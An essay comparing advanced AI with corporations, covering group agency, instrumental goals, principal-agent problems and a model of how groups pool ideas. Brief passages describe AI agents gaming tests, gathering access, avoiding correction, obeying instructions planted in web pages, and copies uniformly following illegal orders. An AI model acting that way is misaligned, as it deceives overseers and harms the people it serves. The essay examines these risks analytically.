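# Will transformative AI resemble a corporation? The arguments on each side

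## What does it mean to compare advanced AI with a corporation?

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often compare advanced AI with a business corporation. Both can pursue goals for years and do things that no single person could, and their goals may differ from what the rest of society wants. People know corporations fairly well after centuries of experience with them, so the comparison might help them reason about AI of comparable reach, which is unfamiliar. The novelist Charles Stross has even called corporations "slow AI". Critics reply that the likeness is too loose to support predictions, because AI systems could think better and act faster than any human organisation, multiply by copying, and pursue ends that no human workforce would go along with.

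### What a corporation is

A corporation is a legal entity that people own and run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. In *Foundations of Corporate Law*, Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017) find the same five features in business corporations across almost every important economy: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors.

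When a baker sets up a corporation to run her bakery, the corporation owns the ovens and signs the lease. Because it is a separate legal person, the baker's personal creditors cannot seize the ovens to settle her debts. Limited liability protects her own property in turn, so if the bakery fails, its suppliers can claim the ovens but not her house. Armour and colleagues defend limited liability mainly when the creditors had a contract with the company and could adjust their terms to the risk. They doubt that it should extend to claims by strangers whom the company injures through negligence, who are the main concern when a technology is dangerous.

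In a large company, thousands of shareholders may own the business, and they can trade their shares without interrupting it. They elect a board of directors, the board appoints and monitors the senior managers, and the managers direct the staff. At each step someone acts on someone else's behalf, which creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests instead of their own. Armour and colleagues read most of corporate law as a response to such conflicts between managers and shareholders, between controlling shareholders and the rest, and between shareholders and the company's creditors and employees. Much of the appeal of comparing AI with a corporation comes from the principal-agent problem, since people also delegate work to AI systems without being able to watch every step.

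Legal theorists disagree about whether a company is anything more than the people in it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, describes one school that sees a company as only a web of private agreements, another that sees it as a fiction created by the state, and a "realist" school that holds that corporations have interests and identities of their own. A realist will find it easier to see a company as similar to an AI system than someone who sees only a web of agreements.

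### The terms on the AI side

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy used the term in 2016 to explain which work on AI it wanted to fund. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser later wrote that most newcomers misunderstood the term and tended to imagine far too small a change. When he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, the shift after the industrial revolution was much larger than anything around the Black Death or the two world wars. Because the definition concerns only effects, either a single program or a hundred million modest ones working together could meet it.

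An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes creating files, doing things on the web and delegating tasks to other agents among those actions. An agent is built around a model, a program that a developer trains once and can then run as many copies of as the available computers allow. These running copies share the same training but soon differ in what they have read and what they are working on. An AI organisation is a group of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a shared goal.

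When someone asks whether the AI resembles a company, "the AI" could mean the model, one copy, or the whole organisation. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, treats the question of which one is meant as a hard problem in its own right, with consequences for legal and technical governance.

Misaligned AI pursues aims that differ from those its makers or society intended. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these intentions might belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A tobacco company that does exactly what its shareholders want is well aligned with them but badly aligned with the public. So calling corporations misaligned might mean that managers cheat the owners or that the company harms everybody else. Fixing one problem can even worsen the other, since managers who serve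 their shareholders more faithfully may sell more cigarettes.

### Three claims in one comparison

Someone who expects AI to be like a corporation may have any of these claims in mind:

- One AI system would act like a company.
- A large group of AI copies would act like a company.
- AI would be about as dangerous as companies have been, and about as governable.

People often confuse the question of whether an AI system acts like a company with the question of how well it would perform and how much harm it might do, but the two need different evidence. The first is partly philosophical. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) presents AI systems and group agents, which are groups that hold beliefs and pursue goals as a single unit, as two examples of a similar phenomenon. On this view, a company makes choices in its own right, and an AI system could do so too. That may well be correct, but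 it concerns what kind of thing each of them is, not how capable or harmful either would be.

Human organisations get much of their strength from combining different people. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how the productivity of firms changes with their size, contrasts these complementary human teams with monolithic AI copies. Groups can also behave differently from their members. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues compared AI organisations with individual agents on 12 tasks set in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The organisations did better at the business goals but worse at keeping to the standards of behaviour set for them, so good conduct by a single agent is weak evidence that an organisation of such agents will behave well.

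The laws that restrain companies were developed for people and human organisations. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents could obey all of these laws and still do serious damage, for instance if billions of them rapidly made small, individually harmless decisions that together caused the damage. Chesterman argues that investigators can eventually trace a company's decision to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to the people who built it.

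Someone can hold one of these views without the others. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims department with ten thousand copies of one model, arranged in teams with supervisors. A retired claims manager finds the result very familiar because the teams divide up the work, send summaries to their supervisors, and lose track of awkward cases that pass between them. She agrees that a large group of copies acts like a company, but she may still deny that it is as safe as her old department. If her bosses had brought in an illegal rule for rejecting claims, she would have expected a few clerks to refuse or call the regulator, whereas ten thousand copies with the same training might all comply. Her neighbour could see nothing company-like in the system and still trust courts and regulators to keep it in check as they do insurers.

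### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Part of the argument is about whether companies are already "superintelligent", which depends on what the word means. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and improves with more minds or better organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do and can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

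Companies come closest to collective superintelligence. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. Both jobs split into many human-sized pieces that people can do in parallel. Adding staff helps less when a job can't be split this way. No number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, so companies lack speed superintelligence. To illustrate the limits on quality, the site suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's general relativity. This guess is plausible, but nobody can test it.

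Today's companies are not collective superintelligences in Bostrom's sense. He uses the term for a system whose performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Companies are current cognitive systems, so they fall short by definition, even if they look impressive beside one person. It is safer to call them strong examples of collective intelligence and to keep "superintelligence" for something well beyond them.

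*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, says in summary that each of the three forms is directly good at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually lead to the others. For example, a collective might build a machine that thinks faster or better than any of its members, and several companies are now trying to do roughly that.

### What people conclude from the comparison

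Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has noticed that people who accept the comparison draw three incompatible conclusions from it, mostly along political lines.

Some conclude that companies are the real threat. They argue that if powerful agents with the wrong goals are dangerous, many companies already are, and governments should control them far more tightly or abolish them.

Others find the same companies reassuring. They argue that corporations have helped make people vastly richer over the last two centuries, with side effects they consider minor, so a misaligned superintelligence of the same sort need not alarm anyone. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* leans this way. It describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage but also as a great force for good, and it predicts that life with sentient machines will be very different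 from the nightmare shown in films. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has made a more careful argument in this direction, which is that the usual case for AI catastrophe seems to prove too much when applied to corporations.

The remaining group holds that companies cause trouble, but societies have found ways to keep them useful without being destroyed by them. People can perhaps learn from those methods how to control AI. Miles thinks this is the conclusion worth discussing.

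Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, rejects the first two uses of the comparison. It objects that arguing superintelligence is no more dangerous than corporations assumes that whatever has a precedent must be harmless. It also objects that insisting corporations are the real danger changes the subject, unless one has already shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. This second objection works only against people who bring up corporations to dismiss AI, since someone can consistently worry about both. Learning from how companies are controlled is the least demanding use of the comparison, because it requires only that some of the methods carry over, not that AI be as safe as a company. The methods might carry over in part.

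Miles also assumed, for simplicity, that companies do not use AI, since otherwise the comparison becomes circular. That assumption is much harder to make now. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that the deployment of AI agents rose sharply in 2025 and kept rising into 2026, even though doubts about reliability and security still held many organisations back. The leading AI developers increasingly use AI internally to oversee other AI, including for safety evaluations, and their human staff may struggle to understand the resulting system of oversight. *How to Count AIs* describes a possible future "A-corp", a corporation with AI managers and AI "employees" below them.

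This overlap affects what we can learn about AI from the record of companies. The retired claims manager trusted her old department partly because it contained clerks who might refuse an order. A company that replaces its clerks with AI agents loses some of that protection, though it is still legally the same company. Its conduct afterwards is evidence about AI as much as about corporations. Any use of companies as a guide to AI therefore has to start with companies in which people did the thinking, as they did for nearly all of corporate history until the last few years.

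## Are corporations goal-seeking agents in the way AI systems are?

People talked about companies as if they had minds long before any company used AI. Reporters write that Microsoft wants a bigger share of some market, or that Boeing believes a design is safe. Such statements could be loose talk about the managers, or they could be literally true. If they are literally true, companies and AI agents have something important in common, because both pursue goals that need not belong to any particular person. But they could still hold those goals very differently, and how they hold them matters more for predicting their behaviour than the fact that they have them.

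### The case that companies are agents

Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, starts from the definition in a leading AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. For them, an agent is anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as a robot's motors. A program that reads keystrokes and writes files counts. Kuipers, a computer scientist, then gets from the textbook to the corporation roughly like this:

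1. A corporation has legal powers of its own, so it can act in the economy on its own behalf.
2. It has goals, makes plans to reach them and uses its resources to carry the plans out, so it fits the textbook definition.
3. It has knowledge. Some of this sits in databases and memos, but most is in the heads and skills of the staff, including their sense of how things get done there.
4. It draws inferences. Some follow fixed business processes. In other cases one person proposes a decision and colleagues check it against the company's goals before anyone acts.
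5. A large corporation is a different agent from any of its members. Apple got rid of its founder Steve Jobs in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent.

Meeting the textbook definition of an agent is weak evidence that corporations resemble AI systems, since a thermostat also senses and acts. The Apple example is stronger. One objection is that Jobs simply lost a fight with other managers. Kuipers accepts that description but thinks the fight was also how Apple made its decision, much as competing signals among neurons determine which one fires. Both descriptions can be true. But the example shows only that Apple was distinct from Jobs, and doesn't show whether it was anything more than the managers who beat him. Kuipers also grants that a tiny corporation is indistinguishable from the people who set it up, so his view doesn't require a one-woman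 bakery to have a mind of its own.

Kuipers does not think companies are people. He doubts that they are conscious, and thinks that without feelings such as shame or guilt they have no conscience of their own. But he does think they have a drive to survive, because companies that fail to gather and protect wealth disappear. He notes that a robot may or may not have such a drive, depending on its design. His point about companies is reasonable but perhaps weak. Selection shapes animals strongly because offspring inherit their parents' traits, but companies copy each other's habits only loosely, so a well-run firm can lose its caution when its chief executive changes.

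Charles Stross (2017) compared corporations to AI in a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He joked that people invented artificial intelligence some time between 1553 and 1844, when Britain set up a register where anyone could form a company for a fee. He likened staff to the cells in a body, since a company can replace them one by one, including a chief executive who damages it.

Stross's main contribution concerns instrumental goals, which are aims such as gaining resources or surviving that help with almost any final goal. Many AI safety researchers expect advanced AI to pursue them. Their stock example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe, and which takes control of everything to make more. Stross argues that companies already pursue money as an instrumental goal. Whether a company brews beer or sells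 life insurance, it needs revenue as mammals need air, and without it the company goes bust or gets bought.

He then calls Tesla a battery maximiser and SpaceX an orbital payload maximiser, but this is overstated. By his own summary, existing companies have several agendas at once: their official purpose, profit, expansion into new areas, and whatever the person currently in charge wants. A company with four agendas is not much like a paperclip maximiser, because the thought experiment depends on nothing competing with the paperclips.

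In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that corporations already behave like the AI that technologists fear. Elon Musk had described an AI that, told to pick strawberries, covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang asks how a machine could be clever enough to do that without considering whether it was a good idea. He calls this ability insight, and says corporations are machines that lack it. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and erodes it by teaching them to accept the market's judgement of what is good instead of their own. Chiang concludes that fears of superintelligent AI are sincere but reflect the technologists who hold them more than any real danger.

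In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), published on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts the likeness but rejects that conclusion. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody infers from this that fusion power will never exist. He also offers a better diagnosis of the trouble with corporations, attributing it to their motives rather than a lack of insight. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, because its employees know it, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge, so more understanding would not help. An AI could likewise fully understand that nobody wanted a planet of strawberries and carry on planting them.

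The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, extends the idea of slow AI to markets, bureaucracies, democracies, ideologies and professions. Building on work by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, he argues that each is a set of rules and norms that processes information and coordinates huge numbers of people, often in ways that nobody inside can follow. Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), a similar essay, compares the market system to a slime mould that formed when countless local markets merged. The claim that these systems process information is convincing. A baker who sees the price of flour double knows to use less of it without knowing anything about the harvest. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes prices and official categories as useful summaries that leave out a great deal.

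But a system can process information without having a goal. The flour market has no goal, and we can explain its prices entirely by what the bakers and millers want. DeLong's wider family therefore helps explain what it is like to live among large systems that no individual understands, but it helps much less with predicting what a goal-seeking AI would do. Within that family, the corporation is the better comparison for making such predictions.

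### How a group can hold a view its members reject

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List defines an agent as having states that represent how things are (its beliefs), states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and an ability to act on both. To decide whether a group really has these, List asks whether we can explain its behaviour without them. Economists routinely treat a firm as a single decision-maker with goals, and theories of international relations treat countries the same way. If the best explanations need these goals, List argues, we have a provisional reason to believe the goals are real, just as we do with gravity. The pedestrians on a street fail this test, and presumably the flour market does too. Workers on strike also fail, since each striker remains a separate agent even though they act together.

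A sceptic can reply that a firm's "goals" are just shorthand for the goals of its managers. The most interesting answer comes from an example about voting, which List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, took from legal scholars. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law says that he is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and otherwise not. The judges see it like this:

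| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority contradicts itself by finding that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it but denying that he is liable. To make its verdict follow from its findings, the court has to vote on the two findings and derive the verdict from them. It then holds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't.

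List and Pettit also describe a worker-owned company in which three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and everyone can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition wins by two votes to one, so if the workers have agreed to vote on the conditions separately, the company makes a sacrifice that all of them oppose.

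A cleverer voting rule would not help. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can do all of the following:

- Handle any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are rational.
- Give every member equal weight.
- Treat every proposition in the same way.
- Always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes whatever follows from them.

The example of the three judges shows why. "There was a contract", "he broke it" and "he is not liable" each have two supporters, so a procedure that weighs judges equally and treats propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself as before. If it rejects them, the court must hold him liable, because it has rejected "he is not liable", but it has also rejected the contract and the breach that liability depends on. The full proof extends this to any group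 of two or more.

Real groups stay consistent by giving something up. Many companies give up equal weight for each member's views. Their directors have the authority to keep the company's commitments consistent whatever the members think, though shareholders may revolt. Other groups settle the premises first and accept whatever follows, or talk until their opinions line up well enough for majority voting to work. Under any of these methods, the group will sometimes overrule its members to stay consistent, so it makes sense to say that the view belongs to the company and not just to the people in it.

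However, the example shows only that a group's judgment can differ from every member's judgment, not that the group wants anything. The three workers can decide that their rule was silly and drop it. One could even draw the opposite lesson from the theorem, that a group which cannot combine its members' views by any fair rule is not a rational agent, only a crowd controlled by whoever breaks the ties. Philosophers still disagree about this. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who studies how individuals synchronise their intentions, and asks in her subtitle whether groups really exist.

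List suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If he is right, the likeness to AI is close. But he also notes that people make up a company, whereas they only design and deploy an AI system. This difference matters a good deal for safety. A company cannot act unless some of its people do, and some of them might refuse, as the retired claims manager expected of a few of her clerks. An AI system that is already running may be able to act without anyone's help.

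### Why companies make poor maximisers

There is some legal support for the common claim that companies must put profit above everything else. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), a Michigan court held that directors must run a business primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court found against the founders of Craigslist, who had protected their company's culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay. Kuipers reads the law as a whole more loosely. In *Unocal* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court let a board that was resisting a takeover consider the effects on creditors, customers, employees and the community. A year later, in *Revlon*, it held that once a sale is inevitable the board must get the best price. Until then, a board can spend money on other things if it can justify them by their long-term value to shareholders. This requirement rarely constrains boards in practice,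 because a competent lawyer can find a long-term benefit in almost any decent act.

Whatever directors are allowed to do, Kuipers thinks that many companies do decide strictly by profit. The more basic obstacle to maximising anything is that companies consist of people. The Arbital entry on corporations, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of an executive who passes up a profitable move because he fears personal legal liability or is busy with other things in his life. This is the principal-agent problem again, but here it benefits the public. Yudkowsky imagines a company that successfully assassinates a rival's chief executive. Much of the company's gain would go to people who hadn't risked prison, so those who would have to take that risk have little reason to try it.

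Yudkowsky also argues that companies don't meet the conditions of the "coherence theorems". These are mathematical results which show, roughly, that if an agent's choices never work against each other in certain ways, it behaves as if it were maximising a single quantity. The simplest violation is to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, since such an agent will pay a little to swap each for the next and end up where it started, only poorer. A board can do this even if every director is sensible. Suppose that three directors rank three plans for some spare cash:

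| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Build a factory | Buy a rival | Pay a dividend |
| Director 2 | Buy a rival | Pay a dividend | Build a factory |
| Director 3 | Pay a dividend | Build a factory | Buy a rival |

Two of a board's three directors prefer building a factory to buying a rival, two prefer buying the rival to paying a dividend, and two prefer paying the dividend to building the factory. If the board votes on two plans at a time, it can cycle through them indefinitely, because each plan loses to one of the others. In a real company, the chair would end the cycle by controlling the agenda, and the company's "goal" would then depend on who the chair is.

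The same looseness appears in companies' instrumental goals. Yudkowsky says companies sometimes act as though they want to survive and sometimes as though their executives are too lazy to respond to a competitor. This fits poorly with the survival drive that Kuipers expects selection to produce. Stross reports that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 share index fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. This might mean companies are not very good at surviving, or that competition has become fiercer and selection stronger. The figure doesn't settle whether companies have a survival drive, partly because a company also disappears when its owners sell it for a fortune.

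Yudkowsky's strongest point is that companies hardly ever act in a unified way against the personal interests of all their own executives, staff and shareholders. Tobacco companies have acted psychopathically towards the outside world, he says, but everyone who works in one would still object to being turned into a paperclip. He can just about imagine a board manoeuvring itself into pressing a button that destroys everyone, including the directors, whereas a paperclip maximiser would press it without hesitation.

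The contrast is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky compares real, muddled companies to an imaginary AI that has a single goal by definition. He admits that individual humans don't satisfy the coherence theorems either, yet humans pursue goals well enough to build bombs and empires. So a muddled company can still be a goal-seeking agent, and a real AI system might be muddled too. To find out, we have to look at how real AI systems acquire goals.

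### Where an AI system's goals come from

Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. The people who wrote it had many different aims, and the model learns to continue all kinds of text, including sermons and ransom notes, so pretraining doesn't give it a single goal. Training a model to predict text doesn't necessarily make it want to predict text, just as natural selection didn't make people want as many children as possible. Pretraining gives the model a large stock of human aims and characters that it can imitate, and later training makes some of them much more likely to appear than others.

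The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. This could give the model something like a persistent goal, particularly when the tasks are long and the model has to keep working through setbacks. The goal may not be the one the developers intended. A coding agent that is scored on passing tests may learn to write good programs or may learn to get past the tests, and somebody would have to read the code to tell which, because the scores look the same.

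Instructions give an AI system additional aims that last only as long as the job, so the same model can raise money for a charity in one conversation and write advertisements for a casino in another. The developer writes general rules, the business that uses the model adds its own, and the user asks for something specific. These instructions can conflict, and the agent may also read a web page where a stranger has planted others.

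Finally, an agent may keep a memory, usually as notes that it saves and rereads later. Such memory hardly existed in 2023. Slee (2023), in *What Kind of Thing is Artificial Intelligence?*, could fairly complain that a chatbot might tell one person it was a squirrel and another that it was a frog, without detecting the conflict. Developers have since given many agents records that last between sessions. These records let an agent follow a plan over weeks of work, but they can also preserve a mistaken idea about its task for just as long.

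Every one of these has a rough counterpart in a company:

| What shapes the aims | In a company | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Staff who arrive with their own wants and values | Pretraining on the writing of many people |
| Incentives | Pay, promotion and the risk of bankruptcy | Reinforcement learning |
| Orders | The charter, the board and the managers | Instructions from developers, businesses and users |
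| Records | Files, habits and company culture | Saved notes and stored memories |

Corporations and AI systems differ most in how incentives affect them. A sales bonus changes what a clerk does at work but not her loyalties, so if it rewards something disgraceful, she can dislike it and perhaps report it. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so there are no separate loyalties behind its behaviour. This is an advantage when developers reward the right things, because the system should need less supervision than a bored clerk, but rewarding the wrong things would change the system more deeply than a bad bonus scheme changes a clerk. Companies do change people too, as Chiang might object, by wearing away their judgement over the years, but this happens slowly and unevenly, and people can quit.

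### More unified, or differently mixed?

One AI agent working alone on a long task probably pursues it more single-mindedly than a company department would, though an AI system's goals may not be more unified than a company's overall. The agent mostly lacks human distractions such as wanting to go home, and it has no mortgage, fear of prison or hope of a job with a competitor. Every copy of a model has also been through the same training, which is a reason to expect the copies to share goals. Customers pay for agents that finish the job, so developers have a strong commercial reason to train away distraction.

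Across many tasks, copies of a model can share a tendency from training even when their instructions conflict. Suppose a supermarket and a group of dairy farmers use the same model to negotiate a milk contract. One copy argues for a lower price and the other for a higher one, as instructed, so they have opposite goals in the ordinary sense. But if training rewarded the model for closing deals, and it now gives slightly too much weight to reaching an agreement, both copies will settle too early. Both clients will get vaguer terms than they wanted, and neither will notice anything odd, because the other side behaved the same way.

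Human negotiators also have faults, but these vary from person to person. One is stubborn, and another wants a promotion. Over a thousand contracts these differences partly cancel, and a manager can spot the worst negotiator by comparing her with the rest. A company's conflicting aims therefore belong to different people and persist from day to day. In AI systems, the explicit aims change with every new set of instructions, while all the copies share whatever underlying tendencies training left. Their aims seem better described as differently mixed than as more unified, at least in systems that developers build this way.

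List's question about what we need to explain behaviour suggests a fairly direct test, which is to give the same model a thousand jobs under different instructions and see which choices stay the same. If all that stays the same is that it follows its instructions, we have no reason to credit it with a goal of its own. If it also keeps gathering access it doesn't need, or avoids being corrected, across otherwise unrelated jobs, then a goal of its own becomes the simplest explanation. The same test applies to companies. The aim of making money predicts an oil company's prices quite well, but is much less useful for explaining why the chief executive bought a football club.

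AI systems could also become more goal-seeking over time. Training on longer tasks, with lasting memory, should favour systems that keep pursuing an aim when circumstances change. This is a reason to expect AI systems to move closer to Yudkowsky's maximiser than companies ever have, though we can't infer from it how close they will get or that their aims will be bad.

### Harm that nobody intends

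Even if companies are as muddled as Yudkowsky says, they could still be dangerous, because a group can do steady harm without a unified goal and without any member wanting it. List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster, because each person had contributed only a part of it. List sees this as a reason to hold the company itself responsible, and he tentatively extends the idea to AI systems.

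The ferry company was careless, which is different from pursuing a harmful aim. Stross's example of the car is closer to what people fear from AI. He sees a paperclip maximiser in the car industry only when it is combined with oil companies, road builders and insurers. Together they form a system that keeps expanding, and about one and a quarter million people die on the roads each year as a side effect. Nobody in the system wants those deaths, but people do well in it by selling more cars, fuel, roads and insurance, and if one of them resigns on principle, somebody else takes the job. Slee makes the general point by citing the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in the 1960s that what a group does need not reflect the interests of its members.

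This replacement of people explains how a company can keep doing harm even though its staff disagree with each other. Not everyone has to share the company's aim, as long as enough people in the right posts do their part, and the company can usually hire them. Internal disorder makes a company slower and clumsier, but doesn't reliably change its direction.

Yudkowsky's button remains a good reply for sudden and obvious disasters, because directors will not knowingly kill themselves to raise the share price. It is weaker when the damage is slow and each person contributes little to it. Stross complains that companies will maximise returns even if they "cook the planet the shareholders have to live on". A director may still approve one more coal plant because her own decision makes almost no difference to the climate she will live in. So the people inside a company protect outsiders best against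 disasters that would clearly and quickly harm insiders too.

Employees have a personal stake in the harm their company might do, because their children breathe the air and their homes may be near the coast. An AI system has no such stake unless its training supplies one. Developers can try to train in a concern for such harms, and they partly succeed, since today's models refuse many harmful requests. But that concern comes from the same training that produced the goals it is supposed to restrain, whereas employees already have it when they join a company.

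## How much smarter can an organisation be than the people in it?

A company with harmful goals is more dangerous if it is also clever, so the comparison with AI depends on ability as well as goals. A company gets more done than any one of its staff, but whether it thinks better than its best member depends on the task, especially on whether people can split the task up or usefully pool their ideas about it.

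### Dividing the work

Aircraft design divides well among specialists. Arbital points out that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could. One engineer might learn enough aerodynamics to shape a good wing, but she wouldn't have time in her career to master engines and avionics too. At Boeing, different people master each subject, and the wing team needs to know how much an engine weighs but not how its turbine blades are cast.

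Miles makes the same point about rockets and adds a limit. A company is good at many more subjects than any one person, but in each subject it is no better than its best specialist. Its engine design, for example, is only as good as its best engine designer. This slightly understates the benefit of specialisation, because someone who spends twenty years on turbine blades gets better at them than she would have as a generalist, though she still works at a human level.

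Other tasks can hardly be divided among people. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010, when computers could not yet beat the best professionals. The company could let its strongest player play alone, but giving half the board to a colleague would make its play worse. Yudkowsky expects such a company to play little better than its strongest employee and to lose to the world champion.

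The closest thing to a real test is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The World Team, as they were called, chose its moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

The World Team played well largely because it had some organisation. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996. To avoid a repeat, Microsoft, which hosted the new game, recruited four young players to recommend moves. One of them, the fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, found a new move on turn ten that opened up the game. She then collected everyone's suggestions and refutations into a single tree of analysis, and much stronger players started sending her their ideas. The voters followed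 her advice on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth, even on the eighteenth, when the other three advisers all agreed on a different move.

So the World Team did best when it resembled a company with a chief analyst and a large research department. It probably played better than Krush could have played alone, and many commentators thought it was at least level with Kasparov after fourteen moves. One game is weak evidence, and this one wasn't purely one mind against many, because Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players and some of the World's members used chess computers. But if play improved quickly as people were added, a team of 50,000 should have beaten him easily.

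Yudkowsky thinks that large-scale corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. He thinks companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often worse than their chief executive. Miles similarly thinks that when one company outwits another, it usually has a few unusually clever people in charge. Neither offers data, but the claim is plausible. A company can divide up the research behind a takeover, with one team valuing the factories and another reading the contracts, but it can't divide up the final judgement about whether to go ahead.

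### Keeping the best of many ideas

A group can still help with a task that can't be divided if everyone suggests a complete idea and the group keeps the best one. Miles built a simple model of how much this helps, in which the quality of each person's idea is drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120, and about one in 44 scores above 140.

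With two people, the better idea equals the average of their two ideas, which is 100 in the long run, plus half the gap between them. The difference between two independent ideas has a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or about 28.3, and the average gap is √(2/π) times that, or about 22.6. Half of that is 11.3, so two people can expect a best idea of about 111.

For larger groups, let F(x) be the chance that one person's idea is no better than x. If n people think independently, the chance that none of them beats x is F(x) multiplied by itself n times. With 100 people, there is an even chance that someone beats x when F(x) is about 0.993, which puts x about 2.46 standard deviations above the mean, at 149. The average is slightly higher than this midpoint, because the best idea is occasionally very good indeed. In general:

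expected best = 100 + 20 × m(n)

Here m(n) is the average highest value among n independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. So 100 people reach about 150, and 1,000 reach about 165.

Miles simulated the model instead of solving it, and the figures in his video are lower: about 107 for two people, 125 for 100 and 135 for 1,000. They are too low for a standard deviation of 20 but fit one nearer 10, which would give 106, 125 and 132, so perhaps he simulated a narrower spread than he described.

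The correction roughly doubles the benefit of having a group, but his conclusion still holds. The first 100 people raise the expected best by 50 points, and the next 900 add only 15. Doubling the first 50-point gain would take more than two million people. Miles left viewers to work out the figure for seven billion people, which is about 228.

A group of 1,000 still does much better than one person. Its best idea scores above 155 nineteen times out of twenty, while one person's idea scores that high about three times in a thousand. But as Miles says, the group will never have an idea that no human could have, because one of its members has to think of it first. We can't use the model to work out whether ten thousand average physicists would have found general relativity, the example that AISafety.info uses. Their best idea would score about 177, but nobody knows what general relativity would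 score.

Slow growth also depends on assuming that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, which makes extremely good ones very rare. The value of business ideas may be spread more like personal wealth, with a few worth thousands of times more than ordinary ones. Under one such distribution, the value of the best idea grows with the square root of the group's size, so a group a hundred times larger finds a best idea about ten times as valuable. This may describe start-ups better than chess moves, and it is one reason investors back dozens of companies at once.

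### When everyone has the same idea

Miles admits that his model is too generous in treating people's ideas as independent. Colleagues read the same reports and often went to the same universities, so when one of them misses something, the others tend to miss it too. We can measure this with a correlation r, which is 0 if their ideas are independent and 1 if they all have equally good or bad ideas every time. Each idea's quality then has a shared part and a personal part:

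quality = 100 + 20 × (√r × shared + √(1 − r) × personal)

Both parts come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part is the same for everyone on a given problem, so picking the best idea does nothing to improve it, and over many problems it averages out to zero. The group gains only from differences in the personal part:

expected best = 100 + 20 × √(1 − r) × m(n)

Correlation therefore multiplies the group's gain by √(1 − r). With r = 0.5, 100 people gain about 35 points instead of 50.

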